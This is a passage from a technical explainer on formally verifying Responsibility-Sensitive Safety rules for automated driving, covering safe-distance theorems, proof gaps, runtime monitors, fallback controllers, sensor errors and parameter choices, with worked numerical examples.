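Strauss and Mitsch also proved both theorems for two cars driving towards each other in one lane. Both cars must brake, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, which is 144.8 m with the example's values. RSS lets the car on its correct side brake more gently than the other, but the formula they verified uses the same braking rate for both.

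### The premises

The safety theorem for one car following another depends on everything in this table.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Between decisions, each car moves along the lane with constant acceleration until it stops | Physics |
| A newly chosen acceleration takes effect at once | Physics, ego vehicle |
| The ego vehicle knows the gap and both speeds exactly | Ego vehicle |
| The ego vehicle makes a new decision at least every ρ seconds | Ego vehicle |
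| The ego vehicle never accelerates harder than a | Ego vehicle |
| When the gap is unsafe, the ego vehicle brakes at b or harder until the gap is safe or it has stopped | Ego vehicle |
| The lead vehicle never brakes harder than B | Other people |
| Neither car drives backwards | Ego vehicle, other people |
| The ego vehicle starts behind the lead vehicle, at the safe distance or further | Ego vehicle, other people |
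| No third party hits or pushes either car | Other people |
| ρ, a and b are positive, and b is smaller than B | The choice of values |

The program also limits how hard the lead vehicle may accelerate, but a lead vehicle that pulls away faster only helps.

A developer can handle several of the idealised premises with more mathematics or a larger margin. Strauss and Mitsch say that if tyre friction were included, the cars' motion would no longer have simple solutions and the proof would need more advanced reasoning about differential equations. It is also unrealistic to assume that braking takes effect at once. If the braking force rises evenly over half a second, a car needs about 6 m more to stop from 25 m/s at 0.6 g. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) extends the definition of safe distance to any braking profile, including one that builds up gradually, and gives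 the resulting formula.

The premise about the starting gap is harder to deal with. If another driver cuts in 15 m ahead at the same speed, the ego vehicle starts out less than a safe distance behind its new lead vehicle. The theorem does not apply to the pair until the gap is safe again. RSS has a separate rule against reckless cutting in, but it constrains the other driver, who has already broken it.

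### A collision in the middle of braking

The proof assumes that b is smaller than B, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) mention this premise only in passing inside the proof and leave it out of the statement of their result. Koopman and colleagues found that without it, the cars can overlap during braking even though they come to rest in the right order. They found these cases by modelling the whole manoeuvre, whereas rederiving the formula from the two stopping distances had confirmed it.

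Suppose the lead vehicle is a loaded lorry that cannot brake harder than 0.4 g, and a developer enters that value for B so that the ego vehicle can follow more closely. The other values stay the same, including 0.6 g for the ego vehicle's braking. From 25 m/s the lorry needs 79.6 m to stop, more than the 72.4 m the ego vehicle needs, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero.

Now suppose the ego vehicle follows 2 m behind. The lorry brakes at 0.4 g while the ego vehicle accelerates for half a second, and the gap shrinks to 1.1 m. The ego vehicle then brakes harder than the lorry, but it is going 3.4 m/s faster when it starts to brake. About 0.4 s later it hits the lorry at a relative speed of 2.7 m/s, with both vehicles moving at more than 20 m/s. If the calculation ignores the impact, the ego vehicle passes into the lorry, drops back out and stops about 9 m behind it. The original formula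 compares only final positions, so it does not detect the crash.

Hasuo explains why the premise prevents this. He considers the worst case, in which the lead vehicle brakes at B and the ego vehicle responds as slowly as the rules allow. If b is smaller than B, the ego vehicle may start slower than the lead vehicle and end up faster, but it cannot go from faster to slower while both are moving. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the ego vehicle stops, so checking those two moments is enough. If b is larger than B, the gap can also be smallest in between, when the speeds are equal.

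The correction by Koopman and colleagues covers that moment. Let w be how much faster the ego vehicle is at the end of the response time, which is (v + aρ) − (u − Bρ). If w is positive and b is larger than B, the gap must be at least

(v − u)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² + w²/(2(b − B))

or the original safe distance, whichever is larger. The first two terms give the distance that the ego vehicle gains on the lead vehicle during the response time. The third gives what it gains afterwards, until the speeds match. For the lorry they add up to 3.9 m.

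The correction is exact only if the lead vehicle is still moving when the speeds match. If it has already stopped, the corrected formula treats it as reversing and gives too large a distance. Behind a lorry at 10 m/s, the original formula correctly gives 59.7 m, but the corrected one gives 95 m. The larger distance is safe but longer than necessary, so a developer would do better to check first whether the lead vehicle stops before the speeds match.

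The safe distance of zero derived from the campus recordings of Certad and colleagues is an example of the same problem. Even if no driver ever braked harder than in those recordings, the corrected condition would require a distance of 1.4 m.

The flaw does not affect the example's values, since 0.6 g is less than 1 g, but it matters to developers who adjust B to the vehicle ahead. The KeYmaera X proof lists the condition among the theorem's preconditions, where these developers are unlikely to overlook it.

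### Gaps in the pencil-and-paper proof

Another check used Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose proof assistant with a large library of mathematics. Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff (2021), in *Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP*, formalised RSS for a French project on autonomous shuttles and robot taxis. A later paper by Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, explains what they found wrong with the original proof. They agree that the theorem is true. Their complaint is about the reasoning, which in their view fails at these points:

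- The argument treats two cars as safe throughout an interval if they are in the right order at its start and at its end. Position curves can cross and cross back in between, even if both cars are braking.
- A car's motion changes abruptly when it comes to a standstill. The 2017 paper mentions this difficulty without dealing with it.
- The argument does not separate the response time, which engineers choose and must justify, from the interval between observations of the traffic. A safety proof should hold for every sufficiently short interval.

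The complaint about crossing curves seems too harsh. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do argue that the gap is smallest either at the start or at the final stop, and for the most extreme manoeuvre their argument is sound when b is smaller than B. But they do not prove that the extreme manoeuvre is the worst one. For example, they never show that a lead vehicle that brakes gently, releases the brakes and then brakes hard is no more dangerous than one that brakes hard from the start. Hasuo calls this claim obvious, and it is true, but it still has to be proved before a proof assistant can verify the argument.

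To close the gaps, Crisafulli and colleagues had to consider every permitted acceleration over every interval shorter than the response time. Their invariant is that the actual gap between the cars always exceeds the larger of zero and v²/(2b) − u²/(2B). This is another form of the rule about stopping points from the KeYmaera X proof, except that the Isabelle/HOL version does not let the cars touch. The proof that driving by the RSS rules preserves the invariant takes about 700 lines. The same invariant works in two very different provers, which is good evidence that the two-car theorem is right.

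Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had also claimed that the result extends easily from two cars to a whole queue. Crisafulli and colleagues agreed on this point. The extension took them only about 100 more lines, because each car has to watch only the one in front.

They also proved that a shorter distance can be safe. The RSS formula assumes that the ego vehicle might accelerate at *a* during the response time, even though the vehicle's computer sets the acceleration. If the car is holding a steady 25 m/s, the acceleration term can be dropped, and the safe distance in the example falls from 40.5 m to 33.7 m. This is consistent with the minimality theorem, which applies to rules that permit full acceleration whenever the gap is safe. The modified rule permits an acceleration only if the gap is long enough for that acceleration. It also makes the ride smoother, because the car can reduce its acceleration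 before it has to brake.

The benefit depends mostly on the response time. Using their own parameter values, Crisafulli and colleagues calculated that at 110 km/h the modified rule cuts the distance from 90 m to 69 m for a response time of one second, but only from 40 m to 39 m for 30 milliseconds. A driver-assistance system that has to allow for human reactions would gain more from the modified rule than an ADS that responds very quickly.

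### Sideways movement, junctions and pulling over

Strauss and Mitsch did not prove the sideways part of RSS, which they left for future work. Along the lane, they could treat the directions of travel separately because a car must stop and change gear before it can reverse. But a car drifting left can start drifting right without that pause.

Crisafulli and colleagues proved a sideways rule for any number of cars side by side. The proof is the most complicated in their paper, with 64 separate cases. They also obtained a rule for staying in the lane by treating the lane's edges as two more cars. But the sideways rule is their own generalisation, and it covers only sideways movement. They were still working on movement in two dimensions, including curved lanes and crossings. The 2017 paper has only a short pen-and-paper argument for the lengthwise and sideways rules together, and that argument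 relies on the definitions having been "carefully crafted" so that the earlier reasoning carries over.

Intersections raise other difficulties because cars on different roads do not share a forward direction. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents a framework for proving control strategies safe at intersections, which it describes as the first of its kind. The framework led to a new RSS condition for intersections. In experiments, the condition prevented collisions, consistent with the proof, without being overly conservative.

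Sometimes a car must do more than avoid collisions. A car with a fault, for example, may have to stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder, two lanes away. If it only follows the RSS rules, it may keep a safe distance from every other vehicle but drive past that place. Hasuo and colleagues developed *goal-aware RSS* to prove that a car both stays safe and reaches its goal.

The method uses an extension of Floyd–Hoare logic, which computer scientists devised to prove programs correct. In that logic, each program has two conditions. If the first is true before the program runs, the second will be true afterwards. Two programs can run in sequence if the first program's outcome meets the second's entry condition. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains how this works for the car that has to pull over. Engineers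 divide the task into stages, such as changing to the middle lane, changing to the shoulder and stopping at the target. They choose a proper response for each stage, then work backwards from the final goal to find what must be true at the start.

With the same braking as in the car-following example, a car that reaches the shoulder at 25 m/s needs at least 53.1 m to stop, so it must finish changing lanes at least that far from the target. This requirement limits the car's position and speed in the middle lane, and working backwards through the earlier stages in the same way gives the condition that must hold now. The car must also keep its RSS distances at every stage. If the condition for the whole sequence holds, the car can begin, and the proof covers the rest of the journey to the shoulder.

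Each of these proofs applies to one kind of scenario. Hasuo shows how to combine them by proving that a car has no collisions if it always either satisfies the condition of some proved rule or is carrying out the proper response of a rule whose condition held when the response began. To use this result for all driving, engineers would need a proved rule for every situation the car can meet. Hasuo expected that to take enormous effort because there are so many scenarios. He was encouraged that a rule, once proved, stays proved, so the collection can only grow. A proved rule can still become useless, though, if traffic changes and its assumptions no longer fit.

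### If everybody complied

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude from their definitions that no collisions occur on a road with several parallel lanes if every car always makes the proper response. They call this result "utopia". They argue that it also holds with junctions, pedestrians and obstructed views, once the definitions are extended to cover them.

The proof considers cars in pairs. Two cars cannot collide without first getting into a dangerous situation, and if both then respond properly, they do not collide. The argument extends to more than two cars because the responses required of any one car never conflict. If a car must brake gently for one neighbour and hard for another, braking hard satisfies both requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would no longer hold if RSS required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because the car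 might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The claim is useful as a test of the rules, because a set of driving rules that allowed collisions even when everybody followed it would be flawed. But the claim holds only if everybody complies, which is an extremely demanding condition. No driver may ever brake harder than the limit, even for a child in the road. A car does not comply if its brakes fail or its sensors miss a motorcycle.

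On any real road, somebody breaks the condition, and the claim then implies nothing about collisions. It does not imply that there will be few collisions if 95 per cent of drivers comply, or even fewer than at 90 per cent. Suppose the lead vehicle brakes at 1 g and the ego vehicle responds exactly as RSS requires, braking at 0.6 g. A driver 10 m behind the ego vehicle at the same speed takes 1.5 s to react and then also brakes at 0.6 g. That driver hits the ego vehicle at a relative speed of almost 9 m/s, or 32 km/h, and may push it into the lead vehicle. Under RSS the driver at the back is responsible, but the crash may also involve both vehicles that followed the rules.

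*Vision Zero*, by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, claims more cautiously that if all road users complied, bad driving decisions would rarely cause accidents, although hardware failures and perception errors would still cause some. It also estimates that a driver-assistance system based on RSS could eliminate about 99 per cent of accidents. The estimate assumes that every vehicle has the system and that it fails in one out of a hundred dangerous situations, so the 99 per cent figure mostly restates the assumed failure rate.

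Hasuo thinks it is unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, because not all human drivers will follow it. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* likewise warns that the assumption that everyone complies may be false, which could reduce the value of a safety proof.

This problem affects the two-car theorem less because the theorem assumes less about other road users. For the ego vehicle to avoid hitting the car in front, that car's driver must brake no harder than B and not reverse, and everyone else must stay out of the gap and not run into either car. They do not all have to follow RSS. These conditions also fail sometimes, but researchers can measure how often, which they cannot do for a world in which everybody complies.

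## Carrying the proof into a real vehicle

The two-car theorem is about a short program and some equations of motion. Before it applies to a car on the road, engineers have to show that the car's software chooses only accelerations the program permits, that the vehicles move as the equations describe, and that the software receives the true gap and speeds. They can prove much of the first condition and monitor the second while the car drives. Proof helps least with the third, which depends on sensors.

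### From the model to code

A car could not run the program that Strauss and Mitsch verified, because the program permits a range of accelerations at each step and a computer has to pick one. They say an engineer must decide whether the car drives freely or brakes when the gap is exactly the safe distance, which acceleration it picks within the bounds, how long it waits before the next decision, and when the run ends.

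A *refinement* proof shows that the software, with these choices made, can reach only states that the verified program can also reach. The safety theorem therefore applies to any refinement of the verified program.

Strauss and Mitsch's example is about as simple as a refinement can be. During free driving, their program always accelerates the ego vehicle at a and brakes the lead vehicle at B, so the proof only has to show that these two values lie within the permitted range. Because the program controls both cars and always picks the worst case, it is a test scenario and not something a developer would install. A planner that also accounts for comfort, traffic rules and the route would have to meet the same condition, and proving that it does would be far more work.

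Strauss and Mitsch then translate the chosen program into Python. They use only a small part of the language (arithmetic, comparisons, assignments, if-statements and loops), and each construct has one fixed translation. They prove that the Python program can reach only states that the original program can reach, so the safety proof also applies to the code. It also follows that if code translated from an unverified model crashes in a test, the model allows the same crash.

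The proof of the translation assumes that Python calculates with exact real numbers, but Python normally rounds to about 16 significant digits. In the 40.5 m example, the resulting error is smaller than an atom, which is negligible for driving, but the theorem allows no error. If rounding makes a gap just under the safe distance come out equal to it, the code may accelerate where the model requires braking. Strauss and Mitsch point to interval arithmetic as a remedy. The computer calculates a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, and the car compares the smallest possible gap with the largest possible safe distance.

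Other tools extend the proof to lower-level code. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, which turns conditions in real arithmetic into machine code for common processors, with a proof that each step is correct. *HELIX* (2026) concerns verified compilation of control systems to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many ordinary compilers use.

If the software does not refine the model, the proof cannot be completed, and a test may then show why. Strauss and Mitsch simulated a rear car with a faulty controller that accelerated as hard as its own checks allowed. At one point the rear car accelerated for one more time step when it should have begun the proper response, and it hit the car in front. They report that switching to the proper response at that moment would have prevented the collision.

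In the car-following example, one extra time step of acceleration would cause a crash. From a gap of 40.5 m, the ego vehicle may accelerate for half a second while the lead vehicle brakes at 1 g. If it then accelerates for another half-second before braking at 0.6 g, it hits the stationary lead vehicle at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). Testing would reveal the crash only in a scenario that brings the gap close to the limit while the lead vehicle is braking hard, so Strauss and Mitsch chose such a scenario as a boundary test. They warn that subtler bugs would take an extensive search to find.

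### Monitoring the conditions of the proof

Even when a program is correct, the conditions of its safety proof can fail on the road. Wet brakes can make the car brake less sharply than the proof assumes, and racing tyres can let the car ahead brake more sharply. A *runtime monitor* checks during driving whether the conditions still hold. Strauss and Mitsch generate theirs with ModelPlex, which derives the monitor automatically from the verified model and proves that it is correct. The monitor takes two successive states of the traffic and tests whether any run of the model could lead from the first to the second. If so, the safety proof also covers the second state.

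Searching through possible runs would take too long in a moving car, so ModelPlex reduces the model beforehand to a formula that contains only arithmetic and comparisons. In the car, the monitor just inserts the measured numbers. For RSS, the formula checks that the verified program permits both cars' accelerations at the current gap. A separate check compares the resulting motion with the model's equations.

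The following cases use the values of the car-following example, with both cars at 25 m/s.

| Observation | Verdict | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 45 m; ego vehicle accelerates at 0.2 g, lead vehicle brakes at 0.5 g | No alarm | None |
| Gap of 38 m; ego vehicle brakes at 0.3 g | Alarm | The ego vehicle must brake at 0.6 g or harder |
| Gap of 45 m; lead vehicle brakes at 1.2 g | Alarm | The lead vehicle brakes at no more than 1 g |
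| Ego vehicle's software orders 0.6 g, but the car loses only 2 m/s in half a second | Alarm | The car should have lost 2.9 m/s |

When an alarm goes off, the engineer knows that the proof no longer covers what is happening and which condition failed, but not the cause. The last alarm in the table could come from wet brakes, a steep hill, a faulty speed sensor or a model that leaves out the time brakes take to build up force.

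An alarm does not mean that a crash is coming, either. Suppose the lead vehicle brakes at 1.2 g when the ego vehicle is 40.5 m behind it. If the ego vehicle accelerates throughout its half-second response time, it crashes. If it instead holds a steady 25 m/s for that time and then brakes at 0.6 g, it needs a gap of only 39.1 m and stops in time.

ModelPlex gives strong protection against bad commands from the car's own software but much weaker protection against other drivers, because of when its monitors can raise an alarm. A monitor can reject a bad command before it reaches the brakes or the engine. But it can detect a lead vehicle braking at 1.2 g only once the braking has begun, and by then the ego vehicle may be too close for any response that the theorem covers.

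A check that traffic moves as the model assumes may also fail nearly all the time. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a model of motorway driving safe and applied it to a neural network in a simulator. The simulated traffic departed from the model so often that a full check of the motion would have disabled their safeguard in most situations. They therefore checked only whether the current state was one from which the proof could continue. This made the safeguard usable, but they no longer checked that the traffic moved as the proof assumes.

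If no alarm sounds before a simulated collision, the model itself is probably wrong, and Strauss and Mitsch use such runs to debug unverified models. On the road, the sensors may also be at fault, because the monitor works from their measurements and raises no alarm about a car they have not detected. Developers can still record alarms across a fleet to learn how often the model's assumptions fail in traffic.

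### A simple controller that can take over

An alarm does little for passengers unless the car then responds safely. The *simplex architecture* provides that response by combining two controllers. An advanced controller, which can be arbitrarily complex, drives most of the time. A baseline controller performs a simple behavior that engineers have proved safe. A decision module monitors the situation and switches between them.

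RSS fits this arrangement well, as Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal Verification of Automated Driving*. In the car-following example, the advanced controller has full control while the gap exceeds 40.5 m. When the gap is about to become too short, the decision module switches to the baseline controller, which carries out the proper response by braking at 0.6 g. The advanced controller resumes control once the gap is safe again by some margin.

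*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* proves that the arrangement is safe and presents this as the first such proof for an architecture using RSS. The proof requires that the baseline controller be safe whenever it starts from a state that satisfies its entry condition, and that this condition still hold at the moment of the switch. It doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works. If the decision module waited until the gap had shrunk to 30 m, the baseline controller would start from a state its safety proof doesn't cover, and the combined system would have no safety guarantee.

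Switching back complicates the proof because the two controllers could pass control back and forth forever and never finish the manoeuvre. The paper proposes either limiting the number of switches or having the baseline controller keep control for a minimum time after each takeover and, once an overall deadline has passed, keep it permanently.

The same logic covers more than one fallback. The paper's main example is again the car that has to pull over. The first proved controller follows goal-aware RSS and reaches the stopping place without a collision, provided the other vehicles hold a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, a second proved controller takes over. It avoids collisions but may not reach the stopping place. Its guarantee assumes less about other drivers, but still requires that nobody runs into the car from behind.

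These are strong results for a system whose main component nobody has verified, but they depend on every premise of the baseline controller's proof. The mathematical program switches controllers the instant its condition fails, but a real decision module checks at intervals, so the interval has to fit within the response time. The results also require the lead vehicle to brake no harder than 1 g. If it brakes at 1.2 g, a baseline controller that brakes at exactly 0.6 g can crash, whereas braking at 0.7 g would avoid that collision even in the worst case. RSS permits harder braking, so a sensible designer would use whatever braking the tyres allow after such an alarm, although no theorem here covers that response.

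Another advantage of the arrangement, according to Hasuo, is that developers can use the proved rules now instead of waiting for a complete set. Engineers have proved rules for only some driving scenarios, and in the others the decision module can let the advanced controller drive. However, a car with a verified safety architecture may still encounter situations that no proof covers.

### Errors in position, speed and timing

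The theorem assumes that the gap and both speeds are known exactly, but a car only has estimates from its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). If engineers can establish a maximum size for the errors, they can increase the safe distance to allow for them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* describes adding distance to the RSS calculation in case the sensors are slightly off.

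Suppose the sensors in the car-following example may misjudge the gap by up to 1 m and each speed by up to 0.5 m/s. If the measurements are the same as before, with both cars at 25 m/s, then in the worst case the gap is 1 m shorter than measured, the ego vehicle is travelling at 25.5 m/s and the lead vehicle at 24.5 m/s. The measurements may also be 0.1 s old when the software receives them. The response time has to be counted from the moment of measurement, so it rises from 0.5 s to 0.6 s.

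| Error | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|
| Gap overestimated by 1 m | 1.0 m |
| Lead vehicle's speed overestimated by 0.5 m/s | 1.3 m |
| Ego vehicle's speed underestimated by 0.5 m/s | 2.5 m |
| Measurements 0.1 s old | 4.0 m |
| All of these together | 8.9 m |

The measured gap must be at least 45.3 m to allow for the position and speed errors alone, and at least 49.4 m to allow for the delay as well. The second figure is almost exactly the gap given by the two-second rule. If every error stays within its limit, a measured gap of 49.4 m guarantees that the true gap is long enough for the true speeds, so the theorem applies again.

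The delay has the largest effect in this example. While it lasts, the ego vehicle keeps moving and gains speed, so it needs more room to stop. Each extra tenth of a second adds about 4 m to the safe distance. In *eRSS-RAMP*, Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) also add the delay of radio messages between cars to the response time. They put this delay at half a millisecond, which would lengthen the safe distance here by only 2 cm. However, they assume that no message is lost, and they tested the method only in simulation. If one lost message took a tenth of a second to replace, it would add 200 times as much delay.

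The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the sensor error never exceeds 1 m. A sensor may be accurate to 1 m nearly always and wrong by 5 m on a wet night, and the proof doesn't cover that night. Koopman and colleagues divide the ODD into many small regions with strict limits, such as a particular range of slope and road grip, and prove the car safe in each, instead of putting the whole statistical distribution of errors through the formula. The uncertainty that remains is the chance that the car has picked the wrong region. This keeps the proof simple, and engineers can investigate that chance by measurement, though they may find it hard to determine.

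Picking the wrong region or misjudging road grip can be dangerous, even when the error seems cautious. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that uses an estimate of the lead vehicle's grip to calculate its safe following distance. On a level road, a vehicle can brake at roughly its friction coefficient times g. If the software estimates a coefficient of 0.8 when the real value is 1, it limits the lead vehicle's braking to 0.8 g in the calculation and gets a safe gap of 32.6 m instead of 40.5 m. A cautious calculation therefore uses a high grip estimate for the lead vehicle and a low one for the ego vehicle.

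### Objects that the sensors miss

Widening the margin by 9 m, or even 90 m, does not help if the sensors fail to detect the lead vehicle at all. The software then has no gap or speed to put into the formula, and it treats the lane as empty. To cover this case in the model, engineers would have to assume that an unseen vehicle might be standing anywhere ahead, and the car could then never move off.

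*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a simulated scenario with a pedestrian on an urban road. Larger position errors made little difference to safety, but safety fell as the system became more likely to lose track of the pedestrian. When the system could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, the planner could not predict where the pedestrian was going and did not brake.

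The formal model helps engineers decide which sensing failures matter for safety. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* counts a failure as relevant to safety only if it stops the car from complying with the model. Missing an object 50 m off the side of the road would not count, because the object does not change the proper response. The paper treats phantom objects as less serious, because unnecessary braking causes no crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. But many do not, and a tailgater would hit a car braking for a phantom object as hard as one braking for a real vehicle.

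The paper proposes reducing misses with two independent sensing systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. The idea is attractive because testing a system to one failure in 10,000 hours is feasible. Intel, which published the paper, owned a company that was building such cars.

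The calculation depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If only one in a hundred camera failures has a cause that also makes the radar and lidar fail, such as heavy snow, the two systems fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as the paper's figure. Engineers cannot derive that share from the equations of motion, so they have to estimate it from tests and experience with the sensors.

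### Planning computed outside the vehicle

Delay becomes a larger problem if the car sends part of its driving task to a computer elsewhere, because its data has to travel over a wireless network and back. In return, the car needs less computing power and energy on board. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) uses RSS to decide when a car may do this. A nearby server plans the car's path, and the car plans for itself when the safety margin becomes too small.

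They measured the system's reaction time by placing a dummy object in front of a simulated car 500 times. In 99 per cent of the runs, the car reacted within 0.319 s when it planned for itself and within 0.450 s when the server planned. Taking back control added an average of 0.054 s if the car's own planner was already running slowly in the background, and 0.096 s if the car had to start the planner first.

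With these response times and the other values of the car-following example, the safe distance is 33.4 m for a car that plans for itself, 38.6 m for one that relies on the server, and 35.5 m for one that relies on the server but may have to take back control. Above 38.6 m, the server can keep planning. Between 35.5 m and 38.6 m, which Dehler and colleagues call the *guarded* situation, the server still plans, but the car readies its own planner. Below 35.5 m, the car takes over and carries out the proper response.

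In six simulated scenarios, each run ten times, this method used the server less than the group's two earlier systems. It also spent less time relying on the server in situations that RSS classes as dangerous. That is a rather easy test to pass, since the new method, unlike the earlier ones, uses RSS to decide when to stop relying on the server. The experiment did not measure whether the method prevents collisions.

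Dehler and colleagues also made eight drives on public roads in the German city of Ulm, using a dedicated 5G network and a second car that provoked critical situations. Seven times, the situation became guarded and then safe again, so the car avoided an unnecessary switch. Six times, the situation went from guarded to dangerous, so the car had time to prepare, and four times it went straight from safe to dangerous. The researchers had added 0.3 s to the response times to make critical situations easier to produce, so these counts show that the switching works but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

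None of this is a proof, and the response times are a particular weakness. The theorem needs a response-time limit that the car never exceeds, but one reaction in a hundred took longer than the chosen values. Dehler and colleagues reply that their software runs about ten times a second, so another reaction would follow a late one 0.1 s later and would very likely be on time. That is reasonable if delays occur at random, but on a congested network they tend to come one after another.

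The published protocol also misses a case. Before the server first takes over, the car checks only that the situation is safe with its own response time, which is shorter than the server's. At 34 m, the car could hand planning to the server and find at the next check that it was already too close. Using the server's response time in the first check would fix this with little downside.

### Learned driving

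Nobody can verify a neural network by reading its code, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers. Prebet and colleagues instead used the monitor's formula to verify one. Their safety proof describes every state the car can reach while it obeys the rules, and the formula identifies the safe commands in each. If the network gives a safe command in all those states, the two cars in the model never collide, however long the trip.

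Prebet and colleagues first found that the simulator did not match its written specification. The command "brake" was supposed to slow the car, but in the simulator it only lowered the target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. A proof based on the specification would therefore not have shown that the simulated car was safe.

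They then trained a new network whose commands directly controlled the car's acceleration. A verification tool searched mathematically for states in which the network's command would be unsafe. In 3.6 hours, it found enough of these states to produce 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting. A second network, meant to be better, led to 4,852. One example is enough to refute the claim that the network is always safe, but the counts don't measure how often a car would meet these situations.

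A network that fails this test may still be usable with a *shield*, which blocks unsafe commands. The network ranks its options, and the shield picks the highest-ranked one that satisfies the monitor's formula. This interferes less than braking fully whenever the network's first choice is unsafe. But the shield, like the proof, relies on correct positions and speeds.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, worked closer to the sensors, verifying small networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. They asked how far fog, night or low sun could shift the steering. They ran everything in a simulator, at a constant 20 mph, on a highway and an urban main road. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in all four conditions.

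The researchers modeled fog mathematically by blending a clear image and a foggy one taken from the same camera position. A blend strength of 0 gives the clear image and 1 gives the foggy one. They did the same for night and low sun. Bound propagation then passes the whole range of blends through the steering network and calculates limits that the steering cannot exceed. These limits hold for every strength between 0 and 1, whereas a test drive covers only one.

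The car had 0.67 m of room on each side of its lane. Ghalan and colleagues calculated the steering error that would use up that room if it lasted 1.85 s, a duration they had fitted to highway drives. They certified a network if the disturbance could not push its average steering error along the route above that limit.

Ghalan and colleagues compared the calculation with drives in the simulator in twelve cases, leaving out clear weather, where the result is trivial. The calculation agreed with the drives in all six highway cases and in four of the six on the main road. In the other two, the network trained in all conditions drove successfully in fog and at night but did not receive a certificate. They explain that the calculation allows the fog to change in strength from one point on the road to the next, which is harsher than any of the drives. A network that is refused a certificate may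 therefore still keep the car in its lane.

They also argue that the method finds failures between the test cases. On the main road, the network trained only in clear conditions had an average error of 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 times the limit in full-strength low sun. At intermediate strengths, the error rose to 1.01 times the limit in fog and 1.87 times in low sun. They think this explains why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

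That explanation seems wrong, because the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was acceptable. Something else must have taken it out of its lane. Averaging over the route may have hidden the problem, since a long drift to the left can cancel a later drift to the right. It is also possible that once the car began to drift, its camera recorded images that differed from the ones used in the calculation. The intermediate failures may be real, but Ghalan and colleagues have not yet tested them by driving the car. They have proved a limit on the average change in steering at selected points along a route, for blends of two images, but not that the car stays in its lane.

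## Choosing the parameter values

The two-car theorem holds for any positive response time, acceleration and braking rates, as long as the ego vehicle's assumed braking is weaker than the lead vehicle's, so it does not show a developer which values to choose. Suppose one developer assumes that the lead vehicle never brakes harder than a city bus, and another assumes it could brake as hard as a car on racing tyres. Both have a valid proof, but only the second developer's vehicle leaves enough room behind a sports car.

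### How far the safe distance moves

In the car-following example, both cars drive at 25 m/s and the safe distance is 40.5 m. The table changes one value at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5 m |
| Response time of 1.0 s instead of 0.5 s | 60.9 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 0.4 g or harder instead of 0.6 g | 70.3 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 0.8 g or harder | 25.7 m |
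| Lead vehicle brakes at no more than 0.6 g instead of 1 g | 19.3 m |
| Lead vehicle brakes at no more than 1.2 g | 45.8 m |

If the lead vehicle's braking rate is set to 0.6 g, the two braking rates are equal and the original formula still works. For lower values, the developer also needs the correction for collisions during braking.

Because the braking rates are in the denominators, an error of a given size changes the required following distance most when the assumed rate is low. Raising the lead vehicle's limit from 0.6 g to 0.7 g adds 7.6 m to that distance, compared with 2.4 m for an increase from 1.1 g to 1.2 g.

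The effect of each value also depends on the others. Allowing for 0.3 g of acceleration adds 6.8 m if the response time is half a second and 14.7 m if it is a full second. A table like the one above doesn't show this. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), which proposes a measure of rear-end risk, varies the response time and both braking rates together. It uses three values of each, including response times of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 s, and reports no conclusion that depends on just one of the 27 combinations. That is good practice for research on traffic, but a car on the road has to use one set of values at a time.

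### Numbers from regulators, researchers and software

Regulators have published very few usable numbers, and even those are easy to misuse. The UN lane-keeping rule sets a threshold of 5 m/s² for an emergency manoeuvre, and IEEE's overview of its draft standard presents this as a precedent for deciding what is reasonably foreseeable. But the threshold applies to the automated car's own braking. The rule doesn't support using it as the lead vehicle's braking limit, which would give a safe distance of 9.9 m, or as the automated car's minimum braking, which would give 51.1 m.

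Germany's braking limit of 10 m/s² for vehicles in front does belong in the formula, but cars can brake harder than that. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which explains the default values in an open-source library for RSS, says modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². If the car in front braked that hard, the ego vehicle would need 5.2 m more following distance than the formula gives with the German figure.

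Intel's defaults are much more cautious than the values in the running example.

| Quantity | Running example | Intel's default |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's response time | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Greatest acceleration during that time | 2.9 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Ego vehicle's minimum braking | 5.9 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Lead vehicle's maximum braking | 9.8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Safe distance at 25 m/s | 40.5 m | 89.2 m |

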